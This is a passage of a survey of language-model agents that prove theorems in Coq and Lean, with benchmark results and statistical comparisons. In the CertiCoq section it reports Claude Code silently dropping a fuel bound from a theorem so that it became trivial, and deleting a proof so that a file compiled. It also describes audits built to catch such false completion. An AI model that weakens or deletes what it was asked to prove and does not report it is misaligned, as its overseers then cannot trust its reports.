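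This situation is rarer in most tests than in real work because test theorems usually come from finished projects, which already contain the helper lemmas that people wrote for their proofs. Lu and colleagues therefore built CoqDev, a set of 1,720 theorems from the commit histories of 14 projects. For each theorem, they hid everything the developers added in the same commit or later. For 23.2 percent of the theorems, the human proof uses at least one hidden definition or lemma from the same commit.

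With GPT-4o and up to three rounds of repair, Adapt proved 651 CoqDev theorems (37.9 percent) and 484 of the 1,171 theorems from CoqStoq's post-cutoff projects (41.3 percent). It could also call CoqHammer at the start and where a tactic failed. It cost an average of 8.5 cents per theorem.

The most informative test concerns who should make the choice. Lu and colleagues kept the three strategies and changed only how Adapt selected one.

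| Method of choosing | CoqDev theorems proved | Average input tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Language model | 651 | 16,348 |
| Hand-written rules | 647 | 24,244 |
| Fixed order | 613 | 11,376 |
| Random choice | 605 | 12,568 |
| Small trained network | 595 | 9,801 |

With regeneration as its only strategy, Adapt proved 519 theorems. Adding the other two strategies and choosing at random raised this to 605, a gain of 86. Letting the model choose added another 46, so most of the gain came from having more strategies rather than from choosing well among them. Two simple rules did almost as well as the model. Under these rules, Adapt searched if a similar proof used lemmas missing from the prompt, and invented a lemma if the goal contained a definition that no available lemma mentioned. The rules cost more because they often chose lemma discovery when it was unnecessary.

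The model's choices were also a common cause of failure. Lu and colleagues examined 100 theorems that Adapt could not prove and found that in 39 it had never tried the strategy it needed. In 25 of these, a necessary lemma existed and the model never searched for it. In another 32, Adapt chose the right strategy but the search or the new lemma failed. In the remaining 29, the model had what it needed but wrote a faulty proof.

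Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 only raised the number of theorems Adapt proved from 188 to 196, out of 500 from CoqDev. With the much smaller GPT-4o mini, however, Adapt proved only 152. The limit of three repairs may have kept Adapt from proving more with GPT-5.2.

### Reconsidering tactics that Coq accepts

Coq gives no error message when a tactic is valid but unhelpful. To catch such tactics, Sun and colleagues' ReCent-Prover has the model review some of its own tactics after Coq accepts them.

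Their example is the CompCert lemma `dl_align_app`, about data items stored one after another in memory. It states that two lists of items placed end to end are correctly aligned from position `pos` exactly when the first list is aligned from `pos` and the second from the position where the first ends. The model begins with `intros l1 l2 pos` and then does induction on `l1`. Coq accepts both tactics, but the proof then gets stuck because the induction hypothesis covers only `pos`, while the remaining items start at `pos` plus the size of the first item. The model should do the induction before it fixes `pos`, so that the hypothesis covers every position.

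An agent that relies on Coq's errors might take many steps with the weaker hypothesis before backtracking. COPRA's progress check would not catch the mistake either, because the new goals differ from the old one. ReCent-Prover has the model judge whether the induction is likely to help. When the model flags a tactic as a mistake, the program undoes the sequence of tactics that led to it and saves the reason for the next attempt. In this case, the model wrote that the hypothesis was too weak, and its next attempt succeeded.

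These reviews require extra model calls, so ReCent-Prover limits them to tactics such as `apply`, `assert` and `induction`, which can create several subgoals or make a goal impossible to prove. It does not review `intros` or `simpl`. It always calls CoqHammer on a subgoal before using the model.

ReCent-Prover also changes how retrieval works. In advance, a language model describes every lemma in plain English and summarizes the strategy of every example proof. For a new goal, the model first writes a plan, and the retriever looks for lemmas and proofs with similar descriptions. This could find the pairs that concerned RocqStar's developers, where the statements differ but the proofs are alike. The method depends on the model writing a reasonable plan before it sees the retrieved material.

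Sun and colleagues report that ReCent-Prover proved 22.58 percent more CoqStoq theorems than the strongest earlier prover, using the same number of model calls. The equal number of calls matters because both of ReCent-Prover's new techniques use additional calls.

### ProsaBuddy: subagents for scheduling proofs

Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) built *ProsaBuddy* for proofs about real-time systems, in which a computer must finish each task before a deadline. It works with Prosa, a Coq library of definitions and proofs about task scheduling. Researchers have found errors in published pen-and-paper scheduling proofs, but proving the lemmas of a single paper in Coq can take several weeks. One lemma, with all its definitions and assumptions, often fills several hundred lines.

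ProsaBuddy extends OpenCode, a general coding agent, with a procedure for dividing proofs. A main agent writes a proof skeleton that states the subgoals and leaves their proofs as holes. For example, a skeleton for `a + c <= b + d` might state `a <= b` and `c <= d` and then add the two inequalities. Coq checks that the subgoals would prove the lemma, and each hole goes to its own subagent. If a subagent fails, it reports what was missing, and the main agent divides the proof differently but keeps the finished parts. Quarry makes a similar check but cannot revise its plan in this way.

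Liu and colleagues' new idea is to give the agents written advice drawn from their own mistakes. They ran an early version of the agent on 65 Prosa lemmas, had a language model analyze the records of those runs, and edited the results into 17 "proving skills". For example, when a Prosa lemma had a long list of conditions, the agent tended to use the tactic `exact`, which requires every condition as an argument. In one case this took 16 lines that the model could hardly get right. The skill is to use `apply` instead, which turns the conditions into subgoals. In that case, a short automatic tactic then solved all of them.

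ProsaBuddy runs in a restricted workspace and audits each finished proof to stop an agent from changing the theorem or weakening a definition. The generated text may contain tactics and queries such as `Search`, but not commands that add axioms or definitions, change notation, or end the proof early with `Admitted`.

Liu and colleagues tested ProsaBuddy on 24 lemmas from scheduling papers, none of which were in Prosa. They report that it clearly outperformed earlier Coq provers and OpenCode alone, and that some of the lemmas it proved need hundreds of tactics. Users can also give it hints about the overall argument. The developers do not yet claim that ProsaBuddy can prove such lemmas entirely on its own. They expect researchers to supply the main ideas and the agents to work out the details.

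## General coding agents that write and recheck whole proofs

ProsaBuddy adds a procedure for dividing proofs to a general coding agent. Kan and colleagues argue that such procedures are unnecessary. Their system, Aria, gives a whole lemma to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and leaves the search method to the agent. Aria has no retriever, no search over tactics and no rules for splitting goals. It checks each proof with Coq and returns any errors to the agent. With Claude Opus 4.7, Aria proved all 4,864 lemmas in four test sets.

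### How Aria proves a lemma

Kan and colleagues first delete the human proof and leave the statement in place. A driver program then runs Claude Code without a user, as follows:

1. The driver gives the agent the lemma's name. The agent has to open the source file to find the statement, and it can also read the definitions and earlier lemmas there.
2. The agent writes a complete proof into the file.
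3. Coq checks the file one step at a time. If a tactic fails, the driver returns the line number, Coq's error message and the goal that was open at that point.
4. The agent revises its proof and the driver checks it again, up to thirty times.

Suppose the lemma is `P /\ Q -> Q /\ P` and the agent uses the assumption `HP : P` where it should prove `Q`. The driver reports the line where the proof failed, and the agent sees that the goal there was `Q`. If the driver reported only that the proof failed, the agent would have to guess which half was wrong.

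Aria keeps one conversation through all retries on a lemma, so failed attempts stay in the model's input. It also continues the conversation for up to six neighboring lemmas in a file, since these often share definitions and proof methods. It then starts a new conversation, because a long history slows the model and makes the relevant parts harder to find.

Once Coq accepts a proof, the agent tries to improve the proof's style in a separate session. In one case it replaced a long row of `done` tactics with a single `try done`. Coq rechecks every rewritten version.

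According to Kan and colleagues, Claude Code's logs show that it often looks for a similar lemma and adapts that lemma's proof. It does this without any instruction specific to Coq, whereas Rango's developers built a retriever for this purpose.

### Checks against false completion

An agent that can edit a Coq file can delete the lemma it was supposed to prove, and Coq will still accept the rest of the file. Aria therefore checks the agent's edits and commands as well as its proofs.

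| Rule | Why Aria needs it |
|---|---|
| No `admit`, `Admitted` or new axioms | Coq accepts a file that assumes the lemma instead of proving it. |
| Every target lemma present and unchanged | The agent could delete a hard lemma or prove an easier one in its place. |
| No new imports | The proof should use only the modules already available in the file. |
| At most 300 seconds per tactic | Some tactics run forever, and Coq then reports neither success nor an error. |
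| No build or delete commands | A faulty build command can leave old compiled files that disrupt later checks. |

The time limit also gives the agent useful feedback, because the driver reports which tactic was too slow and what goal it faced.

Compilation alone can miss many false results. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how coding agents translated CompCert from Coq to Lean. The agents' files compiled, but the first review found 1,091 theorem statements that the translation had reduced to `True`, which takes one step to prove.

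After the agent finishes, Zhou and colleagues compare the theorem statement with the original, scan the file for unfinished proofs, and look for new axioms anywhere in the project. Ryan and colleagues also run Coq's command `Print Assumptions`, which lists every axiom a finished theorem depends on. This is more reliable than searching the text because it finds an axiom however the agent introduced it. They then recheck the compiled file with a separate program, `coqchk`.

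Comparing statements does not catch a changed definition. If an agent redefined "sorted" so that every list counted as sorted, a lemma about a sorting function would lose its meaning without any change in wording. ProsaBuddy's audit covers definitions for this reason. *ProofCoder* describes a simpler protection, in which the agent's only editing tool can change nothing but the proof script.

### Four test sets without a failure

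The main test covered the four core modules of Iris, a framework for reasoning about concurrent programs. Kan and colleagues used every lemma in these modules whose human proof ends in `Qed`, so they did not select easy ones. The Rust lemmas come from RustBelt, a project that uses Iris to prove the safety of Rust libraries such as `Arc` and `Mutex`, which let several threads share data. The last set contains lemmas from three Iris files that nobody had yet ported to Lean.

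| Test set | Lemmas, all proved | Proved at the first check | Most retries for one lemma |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Iris core | 4,257 | 79.2% | 28 |
| Rust libraries | 217 | 73% | 13 |
| reglang | 318 | 75.5% | 6 |
| Lean port of Iris | 72 | 90.3% | 1 |

The Iris run took about 380 hours of model time, or 16 days, averaging a little over five minutes per lemma, compared with almost twelve minutes for the Rust libraries. A few lemmas took far longer. The slowest in the study, a reglang theorem about automata that can read their input in both directions, took 5.8 hours but only four retries, so a limit of thirty retries allows a very large amount of computation. Kan and colleagues used a Claude subscription instead of paying for each token and give no cost per lemma.

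They also did not test Aria without its feedback. The share of proofs accepted at the first check gives some idea of how much the feedback matters, because Aria blocks the commands the agent could have used to run Coq itself. For 3,373 Iris lemmas, the agent apparently wrote a correct proof before seeing any error message. The other 884 needed at least one more attempt. Error messages probably helped with these, but some might have succeeded on a second try without them.

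The researchers compared models on 40 lemmas from one Iris file. Claude Opus 4.7 proved 72.5 percent of them at the first check and all of them within three retries. Kimi K2.6, a model with openly available weights, proved 55 percent at the first check. It eventually proved the rest, but needed up to 24 retries for a lemma and took about seven times as long overall. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed much like Kimi but used two to three times as many tokens. These lemmas have short proofs. Kan and colleagues report that Kimi often failed on proofs of more than about fifty lines, even after thirty retries, while Opus wrote correct proofs of over two hundred lines, but they give no counts.

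### What full coverage does and does not establish

Iris first appeared in 2015, and its Coq proofs are public, as are those of RustBelt and reglang. Claude's training data may well include all three. Kan and colleagues say that the agent could not look the proofs up, because it had no network access or version history, and that its proofs differ from the originals, apart from trivial one-line proofs.

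That makes word-for-word copying unlikely, but a model can remember which lemma or induction a proof needs and still write the script differently. Kan and colleagues also don't measure how different the proofs are. It is unclear how many human proofs the agent could read in the surrounding files, because they write in one place that they removed only the proof under test and in another that they removed the target proofs. This matters because neighboring proofs greatly improved the results of Rango and of the models that Bayazıt and colleagues tested.

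The 72 Lean lemmas are a better test, since no Lean proofs of them existed for the model to memorize. But the corresponding Coq proofs were public, and a model that knew those could translate the argument. Kan and colleagues also ran Aria on the 49 Coq lemmas in the corresponding files, where it proved 75.5 percent at the first check, compared with 90.3 percent in Lean. If Aria had mainly been recalling text, it would probably have done better in Coq. However, the Lean version divides the same material into more and smaller lemmas, which the researchers think made them easier to prove. The Lean result therefore shows that Aria can write proofs it could not have copied, but not that it can find a new argument.

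In all four tests, as in those of earlier provers, people had already divided the work into lemmas, so Aria did not have to discover any of Iris's structure. The effect of smaller lemmas suggests that this is a limit of the tests.

Kan and colleagues conclude that the strategies built into earlier provers are unnecessary and even limiting. Their main comparison is with Rango, which proved 13.2 percent of reglang. But Aria used a far stronger model than Rango and had no comparable time limit, so the difference could come from the model, the amount of computation or the freedom given to the agent. Testing the effect of that freedom would require running both methods with the same model and computing budget.

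The tests also don't include CompCert. Iris may be the harder target, but its proofs differ from CompCert's. Iris proofs depend on its own logic and tactics, while CompCert's rely heavily on simulation arguments and large case analyses.

### Coding agents on CoqStoq

Zhou and colleagues make some of the missing comparisons. They ran three general coding agents (Claude Code, OpenCode and OpenAI's Codex) and their own agent, RAIN, on 100 randomly chosen CoqStoq theorems, using the same models. Each agent made ten separate attempts at every theorem, with thirty minutes for each.

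| Model | Agent | Average success rate per attempt | Theorems proved at least once |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 94.7% | 96 |
| GPT-5.4 | RAIN | 92.7% | 95 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | Claude Code | 85.7% | 93 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | OpenCode | 86.3% | 91 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | RAIN | 89.8% | 94 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | Claude Code | 24.2% | 51 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | OpenCode | 26.4% | 48 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | RAIN | 36.7% | 55 |

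The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of agent. Replacing Qwen with DeepSeek raised Claude Code's success rate by more than 60 percentage points. Replacing Claude Code with RAIN added four points with DeepSeek and twelve with Qwen. With GPT-5.4, the general agent did slightly better than the specialized one. This supports Kan and colleagues' view for strong models, though a weaker model still benefits from tools made for proofs.

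Specialized tools can also save money. On the theorems that both agents could prove, an attempt with DeepSeek cost an average of 2.8 cents in Claude Code and 1.4 cents in RAIN. With GPT-5.4, the averages were 62 cents in Codex and 52 cents in RAIN.

RAIN saves work mainly by giving the model more information after an error. Compiling a Coq file from the command line shows which tactic failed but not the goal and assumptions at that point, so RAIN inserts a temporary command before the failed tactic to obtain them. Like Cobblestone, it also replaces the failed part with `admit` so that Coq can continue and find up to two more errors. In a separate run with both features removed, RAIN's success rate per attempt fell from 90.9 to 86.8 percent. The full version cost about a quarter less than the reduced one.

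About 59 of the 100 theorems should come from CompCert, although the published tables do not list its results separately. In the run that Zhou and colleagues examined, RAIN proved 95 theorems in at least one of ten attempts. All five failures came from the four-color project, so RAIN proved every CompCert theorem in the sample. Codex failed on only four theorems. Even if all four came from CompCert, it would have proved more than 90 percent of the CompCert theorems.

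CompCert's proofs have been public for years, so leakage remains a concern here too. The best evidence against leakage comes from Parcas, the project that appeared after the DeepSeek model was released. Claude Code proved 88.4 percent of Parcas's theorems per attempt and OpenCode 90.1 percent, slightly better than on CoqStoq, so these agents can evidently prove many theorems they have not seen. Parcas also deals with separation logic, which Iris is based on, so its theorems are closer to Aria's main test than most of CoqStoq's are. But Parcas provides little evidence about long compiler proofs, and RAIN's success rate per attempt on CoqStoq fell from 95.7 percent to 51.8 percent for the 11 theorems whose human proofs had more than thirty steps.

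### A new proof for CertiCoq

In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Zoe Paraskevopoulou describes a task much closer to building a verified compiler. She used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 to prove a previously unproven theorem about CertiCoq, which compiles programs written in Coq's own language to C and WebAssembly.

The theorem covers a compiler pass that puts programs into administrative normal form (ANF), in which every intermediate result has a name. For example, `f (g x)` becomes:

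```
let y = g x in
let r = f y in
r
```

CertiCoq can instead use continuation-passing style (CPS), in which each function receives the rest of the computation as an extra argument. Human experts, including Paraskevopoulou, had spent several months proving the CPS pass correct. She asked Claude Code to apply the same proof method to ANF.

The main theorem has to describe how a piece of translated code behaves inside a larger program. Suppose the source expression `e` has the value `v`, and the compiler translates `e` into code `C` that stores its result under the name `r`. In simplified form, the theorem states:

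```
for every continuation k,
  running C and then k   matches   running k with r set to the translation of v
```

Here, the continuation `k` is whatever code comes next. The theorem must hold for every `k` because the proof uses it with different continuations. For example, the compiler translates a program that computes `e1`, names the result and then computes `e2` into `C1` followed by `C2`. To prove this case, one applies the theorem to `e2` with the continuation `k`, and to `e1` with the continuation "`C2`, then `k`". Claude Code left the continuation out of its first version of the statement and corrected the statement after Paraskevopoulou pointed this out.

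The proof took about 96 hours over five days, during which Claude Code compiled files or ran the build tool 872 times. The paper sometimes gives the proof's length as about 6,000 lines, but its detailed table lists 7,783, compared with 5,294 for the CPS proof. The extra length comes partly from ANF's own difficulties and partly, Paraskevopoulou suggests, from the model's wordier style.

### What the humans did and what went wrong

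Claude Code first tried to complete about 1,200 lines of an ANF proof that people had abandoned because of its complexity. It made some progress, then repeated similar failed attempts. It did much better after Paraskevopoulou told it to start again and follow the CPS proof. This complete proof of a closely related theorem was therefore an important part of the setup.

She sent 114 prompts. Many only named the next lemma or told the agent to continue, and it sometimes worked for hours without help. A few prompts supplied mathematical ideas. In one difficult case, a list of variables could contain the same name twice, and she suggested proving that the corresponding values must then be equal. She also sketched helper lemmas and told the agent to check that they were true before trying to prove them. Near the end, she corrected two tactics by hand.

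Paraskevopoulou did other work during the five days and did not record how long she spent supervising, so comparing 96 hours with several months does not measure the human labor saved. The CPS team had also invented the proof method, which the ANF proof reused.

The most serious problem arose with programs that run forever. The CPS proof handles them with "fuel", a limit on the number of steps a program may take. If the source program runs out of fuel, the translated program must also run out, with at least as much fuel. This requirement fails for ANF because the translated program can take fewer steps. For example, applying one variable to another takes three steps in the source language but only two after translation.

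Claude Code removed the bound on fuel from the statement without reporting this obstacle, and filled the remaining requirement with zero, which made that part trivial to prove. The change was discovered only when the top-level theorem needed the original bound. Claude Code later explained the obstacle and produced a counterexample, but it could not repair the proof. Unlike CompCert's theorem, the final theorem covers only programs that terminate.

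On another occasion, a file compiled because the agent had deleted the proof in question, as Paraskevopoulou pointed out to it. Aria's rule that every target lemma must remain would probably have caught this. It might not have caught the weakened theorem, because the agent had written that statement itself, so there was no fixed original to compare it with. When an agent writes both the statement and the proof, a person still has to review the statement.

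Other mistakes mostly wasted time. Claude Code wrongly assumed that two variables could never have the same name and had to add another case. It also rewrote lemmas that already existed in other files. For the conceptually simplest part of the work, it copied the CPS proof and tried to fix the errors one by one, which took 132 compilations. It received only the compiler's messages, not the proof state, and had to recompile after every change. RAIN's extra feedback addresses this problem. The conversation also kept exceeding the model's input limit, so Claude Code had to summarize it 101 times. After summarizing, it sometimes reread files it had already studied.

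### Agents working on CompCert itself

Wang and colleagues' project is much larger. One expert directed many agents at once in Codex, first with GPT-5.6 Sol and later with GPT-6 Astra, to reproduce the verified part of CompCert 3.17 in Lean. Agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements, and reviewers compared the translations with the Coq source. Other agents then proved the theorems. After about six weeks, they had completed all 4,908 recorded proof obligations, including semantic preservation for the whole compiler.

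The agents did most of this without technical help. Only three of the expert's 1,071 messages gave technical direction, and most of the others organized the work. When the expert stopped the automatic stage, 471 obligations were still unproved, and the agents finished them in sessions that the expert supervised file by file. The recorded work used about 83.5 billion tokens, most of them cached input.

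The agents were translating, so they could consult CompCert's existing Coq proofs. The translation is good evidence that they can manage a very large proof project, but weaker evidence that they could have found the proofs on their own. The Lean proofs also cannot show that every definition matches the original. To test whether the definitions match, Wang and colleagues ran both compilers on more than 18,000 programs and compared the intermediate code, which was identical after every stage they checked.

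A difficult proof sometimes revealed a mistake in the translation. The translation of one theorem about floating-point numbers had omitted two assumptions about the number format. The agents built a counterexample and had Lean verify it, rather than weakening the theorem. The counterexample justified restoring the assumptions, and the agents then completed the proof.

Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment on the Coq version, giving GPT-6 Astra 24 hours of active working time to make CompCert produce faster programs while preserving its correctness theorem. Twenty-nine small test programs ran 2.3 percent faster when compiled with the best resulting version than with the original. The improvement is modest, but the agent had to keep the compiler and its proof consistent, as CompCert's developers must after every change.

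Given the same amount of time, the agent achieved an 11.7 percent improvement in Lean. It completed 106 full builds there but only 40 in Coq, so it could test more ideas. Wang and colleagues ran only one experiment in each system, and they caution that the model's familiarity with Lean, the organization of the code or the agent's particular choices could explain the difference.

### One attempt without feedback

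Ryan and colleagues instead gave six open-weight models one attempt at each of 100 CoqStoq theorems. The models saw the theorem and everything before it in the file, but they could not search the project or run Coq. Each answer could contain at most 4,096 tokens.

| Model | Proved out of 100 | CompCert theorems proved out of 10 | Common failures |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 12 | 2 | Conflicts with the project's libraries or notation |
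| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 8 | 2 | Conflicts with the project's libraries or notation |
| DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite, 16 billion | 1 | 0 | 93 syntax errors |
| Qwen 3.5, 35 billion | 0 | 0 | 98 answers cut off |
| Mistral Small 3.1, 24 billion | 0 | 0 | 60 syntax errors, 28 answers cut off |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 0 | 0 | 59 answers cut off, 41 syntax errors |

Together, the six models proved 15 different theorems. A simple script that tried three standard Coq tactics proved seven, and four of the models each proved fewer than that. But the models together proved 11 theorems that the script could not, including some from CompCert, where the script proved none.

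Many of these failures are weak evidence about the models' mathematical ability. Almost all of Qwen's answers reached the length limit before they were complete, and a single syntax error was enough to make a script fail. An agent could correct such an error after one message from Coq. The six models also generated all 600 answers in about 17 minutes on four GPUs, while Aria averaged over five minutes per Iris lemma.

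Qwen allows a rough comparison with and without an agent. According to Zhou and colleagues, Qwen3.5-Flash is the same 35-billion-parameter model that Ryan and colleagues used. It proved nothing in the pilot, which allowed a single short answer, but proved about a quarter of the theorems per attempt in Claude Code or OpenCode. The two samples of theorems differ, and Zhou and colleagues also let the model reason at length before answering, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of feedback from Coq. It does suggest that the zero in the pilot reflects the test conditions as much as the model.

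*ProofCoder* gives more direct evidence about how an agent uses feedback. Its agent can inspect earlier proof states, query Coq and replace the end of a script while keeping the part that works. Before each action, the model writes a short explanation of the current problem and its plan. The agent proved at best 60 percent of 280 lemmas about C programs and the Linux kernel, while AutoRocq proved 47 percent at about twice the cost.

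ProofCoder's agent, for example, proved the array lemma that AutoRocq failed to prove. It first applied the loop invariant to an index `i1`, which left the subgoal `i1 < i`, but the assumptions only gave `i1 <= i`. The agent went back and treated `i1 = i` as a separate case. When its next tactic failed there, it looked up the definition of `is_sint32`, unfolded it and finished the proof without changing the rest.

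Without the written explanations, the agent proved fewer lemmas at a higher cost and backtracked four to six times as often. Whether it wrote one tactic at a time or a whole proof made little difference to its success rate.

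## Success rates on the same theorems

A prover's success rate depends heavily on the theorems it attempts. With the same model, AutoRocq proved 48.0 percent of the library lemmas in its tests but only 30.9 percent of the obligations from C programs. A higher percentage in a different paper is therefore weak evidence of a better prover. Tests in which several tools attempted the same theorems are more reliable. The studies of PALM, Cobblestone and AutoRocq do not include CompCert, so the best comparison for compiler proofs is still the one in the Rango study.

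### Rango, Tactician and Proverbot9001

Thompson and colleagues ran these three tools under Coq 8.18 on the whole CoqStoq benchmark and on the two post-cutoff projects. In the table, Rango's lead is how many more theorems it proved than the other tool, as a percentage of that tool's total.

| Theorems | Number | Rango | Tactician | Proverbot9001 | Lead over Tactician | Lead over Proverbot9001 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
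| CompCert | 6,091 | 1,977 (32.5%) | 1,427 (23.4%) | 1,308 (21.5%) | 39% | 51% |
| Other 11 projects | 4,305 | 1,348 (31.3%) | 1,148 (26.7%) | 699 (16.2%) | 17% | 93% |
| Whole benchmark | 10,396 | 3,325 (32.0%) | 2,575 (24.8%) | 2,007 (19.3%) | 29% | 66% |
| Post-cutoff projects | 1,171 | 352 (30.1%) | 331 (28.3%) | 217 (18.5%) | 6% | 62% |

Rango proved 750 more benchmark theorems than Tactician, and CompCert accounts for 550 of that difference. Rango's lead is therefore larger than the published 29 percent on compiler proofs and smaller elsewhere. The two tools proved the same number of theorems in PolTac, and Tactician proved three more in Zfc. Proverbot9001 also did relatively well on CompCert, the project its developers first trained and tested it on.

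Retrieval seems to account for all of Rango's lead. Without retrieval, Rango proved 93 of 500 sampled benchmark theorems, or 18.6 percent. A score on 500 theorems can vary by chance by about 3.5 percentage points either way. The language model alone was therefore about as good as Proverbot9001's much smaller networks, and probably worse than Tactician. This comparison applies only to Rango's small model, not to the far stronger models that coding agents use.

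Graph2Tac was harder to include because it had trained on nine of the 12 benchmark projects and runs only on Coq 8.11. Thompson and colleagues therefore compared it with Rango on 496 theorems from the other three projects. They kept only theorems whose statements were identical in the old and new versions of each project. The definitions behind a statement may still have changed, so a proof for one version may not work in the other.

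| Project | Theorems | Rango | Graph2Tac |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PolTac | 152 | 127 | 138 |
| Zfc | 207 | 75 | 59 |
| DBLib | 137 | 74 | 68 |
| Total | 496 | 276 (55.6%) | 265 (53.4%) |

Rango's lead of 11 theorems is small enough to be due to chance, even ignoring the version mismatch. None of the three projects is a compiler, so the test doesn't show which tool is better on CompCert.

### Leakage or a change of subject

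Either leakage or the change of subject could explain why Rango's lead over Tactician falls from 29 percent on the benchmark to 6 percent on the post-cutoff projects. Rango's success rate fell by only two points, and most of the change came from Tactician, whose rate rose from 24.8 to 28.3 percent. Leakage cannot explain that rise, so the newer theorems must suit Tactician better. Leakage could still explain why Rango did not also improve.

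CompCert and the other 11 benchmark projects were all public before the cutoff, yet Rango's lead is 39 percent on CompCert and 17 percent on the rest. The lead can therefore shrink by more than half outside compiler proofs even when all the projects predate the cutoff. Leakage may have caused the further drop to 6 percent on the newer projects, but so may differences between individual projects. The lead ranges from minus 4 percent in Zfc to 44 percent in Huffman among the older projects, and is 14 percent in coq-bb5 and minus 1 percent in PnVRocqLib among the newer ones.

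The comparison with Proverbot9001 is no more conclusive. Rango's lead over it is 62 percent on the newer projects, which is close to its lead on the whole benchmark but below its 93 percent lead on the benchmark without CompCert.

Testing on a compiler project newer than Rango's base model would help distinguish between the two explanations. The comparison includes old compiler proofs, old proofs on other subjects and new mathematics, but no new compiler proofs, so it cannot show how much of the 39 percent lead on CompCert would remain on a compiler the model had never seen.

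On the main benchmark, Rango and Tactician differed on 18 percent of the theorems, with exactly one of them finding a proof. At that rate, they would differ on about 206 of the 1,171 newer theorems, and a lead of 21 could easily arise by chance between equally good tools.

### Cobblestone and PALM on 400 theorems

Kasibatla and colleagues compared Cobblestone with other tools on four samples of 100 theorems. For one baseline, they asked GPT-4 for up to 20 separate whole proofs. For another, they kept the part of a proof before the first error and asked GPT-4 to continue from there. A dash means the tool does not support the sample's Coq version.

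| Tool | CoqGym | coq-wigderson | PnVRocqLib | coq-bb5 | All 400 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cobblestone | 48 | 38 | 44 | 43 | 173 |
| PALM, fifteen runs | 52 | 30 | 35 | 41 | 158 |
| PALM, one run | 34 | 16 | 16 | 23 | 89 |
| Rango | – | – | 30 | 43 | – |
| CoqHammer | 30 | 27 | 23 | 27 | 107 |
| GPT-4, continuing after errors | 31 | 21 | 33 | 22 | 107 |
| GPT-4, 20 whole proofs | 25 | 19 | 25 | 31 | 100 |
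| Tactician | – | 13 | 23 | 22 | – |
| Proverbot9001 | 17 | 10 | 12 | 23 | 62 |
| Cobblestone or PALM | 61 | 42 | 50 | 52 | 205 |
| All tools together | 63 | 48 | 59 | 61 | 231 |

Cobblestone proved almost twice as many theorems as one run of PALM, but it also used far more computation. On the CoqGym sample, it averaged about 59,000 tokens per theorem, compared with 3,700 for PALM. To compare them at a similar number of tokens, Kasibatla and colleagues ran PALM fifteen times and counted a theorem as proved if any run succeeded. This reduced Cobblestone's lead from 84 theorems to 15.

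To judge the remaining 15 theorems, one has to look at where the two tools disagreed. Both proved 126 theorems and both failed on 195, and these results say nothing about which tool is better. Only Cobblestone proved 47, and only PALM, in its fifteen runs, proved 32. If the tools were equally good, each of these 79 disagreements would be like a coin toss. A standard paired test, known as McNemar's test, measures how unusual the split is:

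z = (|47 − 32| − 1) / √(47 + 32) = 14 / 8.9 ≈ 1.6

If two tools were equally good, a value at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in nine. Researchers usually require a probability below one in twenty, which here would have taken a split of at least 49 to 30. Cobblestone's estimated advantage in success rate is 3.75 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.6 to 8.1 points. The results on the 400 theorems therefore rule out a large advantage for PALM but are compatible with no difference.

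A larger test would be affordable. If the true difference is 3.75 points and the tools' results differ on the same share of theorems, a test of about 1,100 theorems would have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference. At $1.25 per theorem, Cobblestone's part would cost about $1,400.

The samples in the combined result also differ in which tool did better. In CoqGym, PALM alone proved 13 theorems and Cobblestone alone proved 9. In the three projects newer than GPT-4's training data, Cobblestone alone proved 38 and PALM alone proved 19, a split so uneven that it would occur by chance only about one time in fifty. However, comparing several subsets makes a striking result more likely to appear by chance. Leakage also does not obviously explain why PALM did better on the older theorems, since both tools used GPT-4.

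Four hundred theorems are enough to detect larger differences. CoqHammer, Tactician and Proverbot9001 together proved 141. Cobblestone proved 46 that none of those three did, and missed 14 that at least one of them proved. If Cobblestone and the three tools combined were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than one time in 10,000.

The comparison between Cobblestone and Rango is less certain. The results table reports that at least one of the two tools proved 47 percent of the theorems on PnVRocqLib and 54 percent on coq-bb5. Together with each tool's own rates, this implies that Cobblestone alone proved 28 theorems, Rango alone proved 14, and both proved 59. The paper's text gives 28, 15 and 55, which do not add up to either tool's total. If the tools were equally good, a split at least as uneven as the table's would occur a little less than one time in twenty, the usual threshold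 for statistical significance, while one at least as uneven as the text's would occur about one time in fifteen. All of Cobblestone's advantage comes from PnVRocqLib, where it alone proved 17 theorems and Rango alone proved 3. On coq-bb5, each tool proved 11 that the other did not.

### AutoRocq and its five baselines

Tu and colleagues tested AutoRocq and five other provers on three sets of theorems. The library lemmas come from seven projects in both CoqGym and CoqStoq. The paper reports some results as relative improvements, and the counts below are calculated from them.

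| Prover | Library lemmas (1,717) | C program obligations (641) | Linux lemmas (60) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AutoRocq | 824 (48.0%) | 198 (30.9%) | 12 |
| Rango | 715 (41.6%) | 139 (21.7%) | 3 |
| COPRA | over 500 | 179 (27.9%) | 7 |
| PALM | over 500 | 65 (10.1%) | 10 |
| QEDCartographer | 302 (17.6%) | 134 (20.9%) | 3 |
| Proverbot9001 | at least 302 | 131 (20.4%) | 2 |

Thompson and colleagues' results for the same seven projects allow a rough check of the library scores. They counted only one more theorem than Tu and colleagues, and Rango proved 686, Tactician 611 and Proverbot9001 407. Rango's score differs by only 29 lemmas between the two studies. Tu and colleagues left out Tactician, which would probably have been one of the stronger baselines.

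COPRA is the most informative baseline for the program obligations because it used the same model as AutoRocq, GPT-4.1. AutoRocq proved 19 more obligations than COPRA. All five baselines together proved only 19 that AutoRocq missed. Even if COPRA had proved all of these, AutoRocq would have proved 38 that COPRA missed. A split of 38 to 19 would rarely occur by chance if the obligations were independent, but obligations from the same program tend to be similar, which weakens the evidence.

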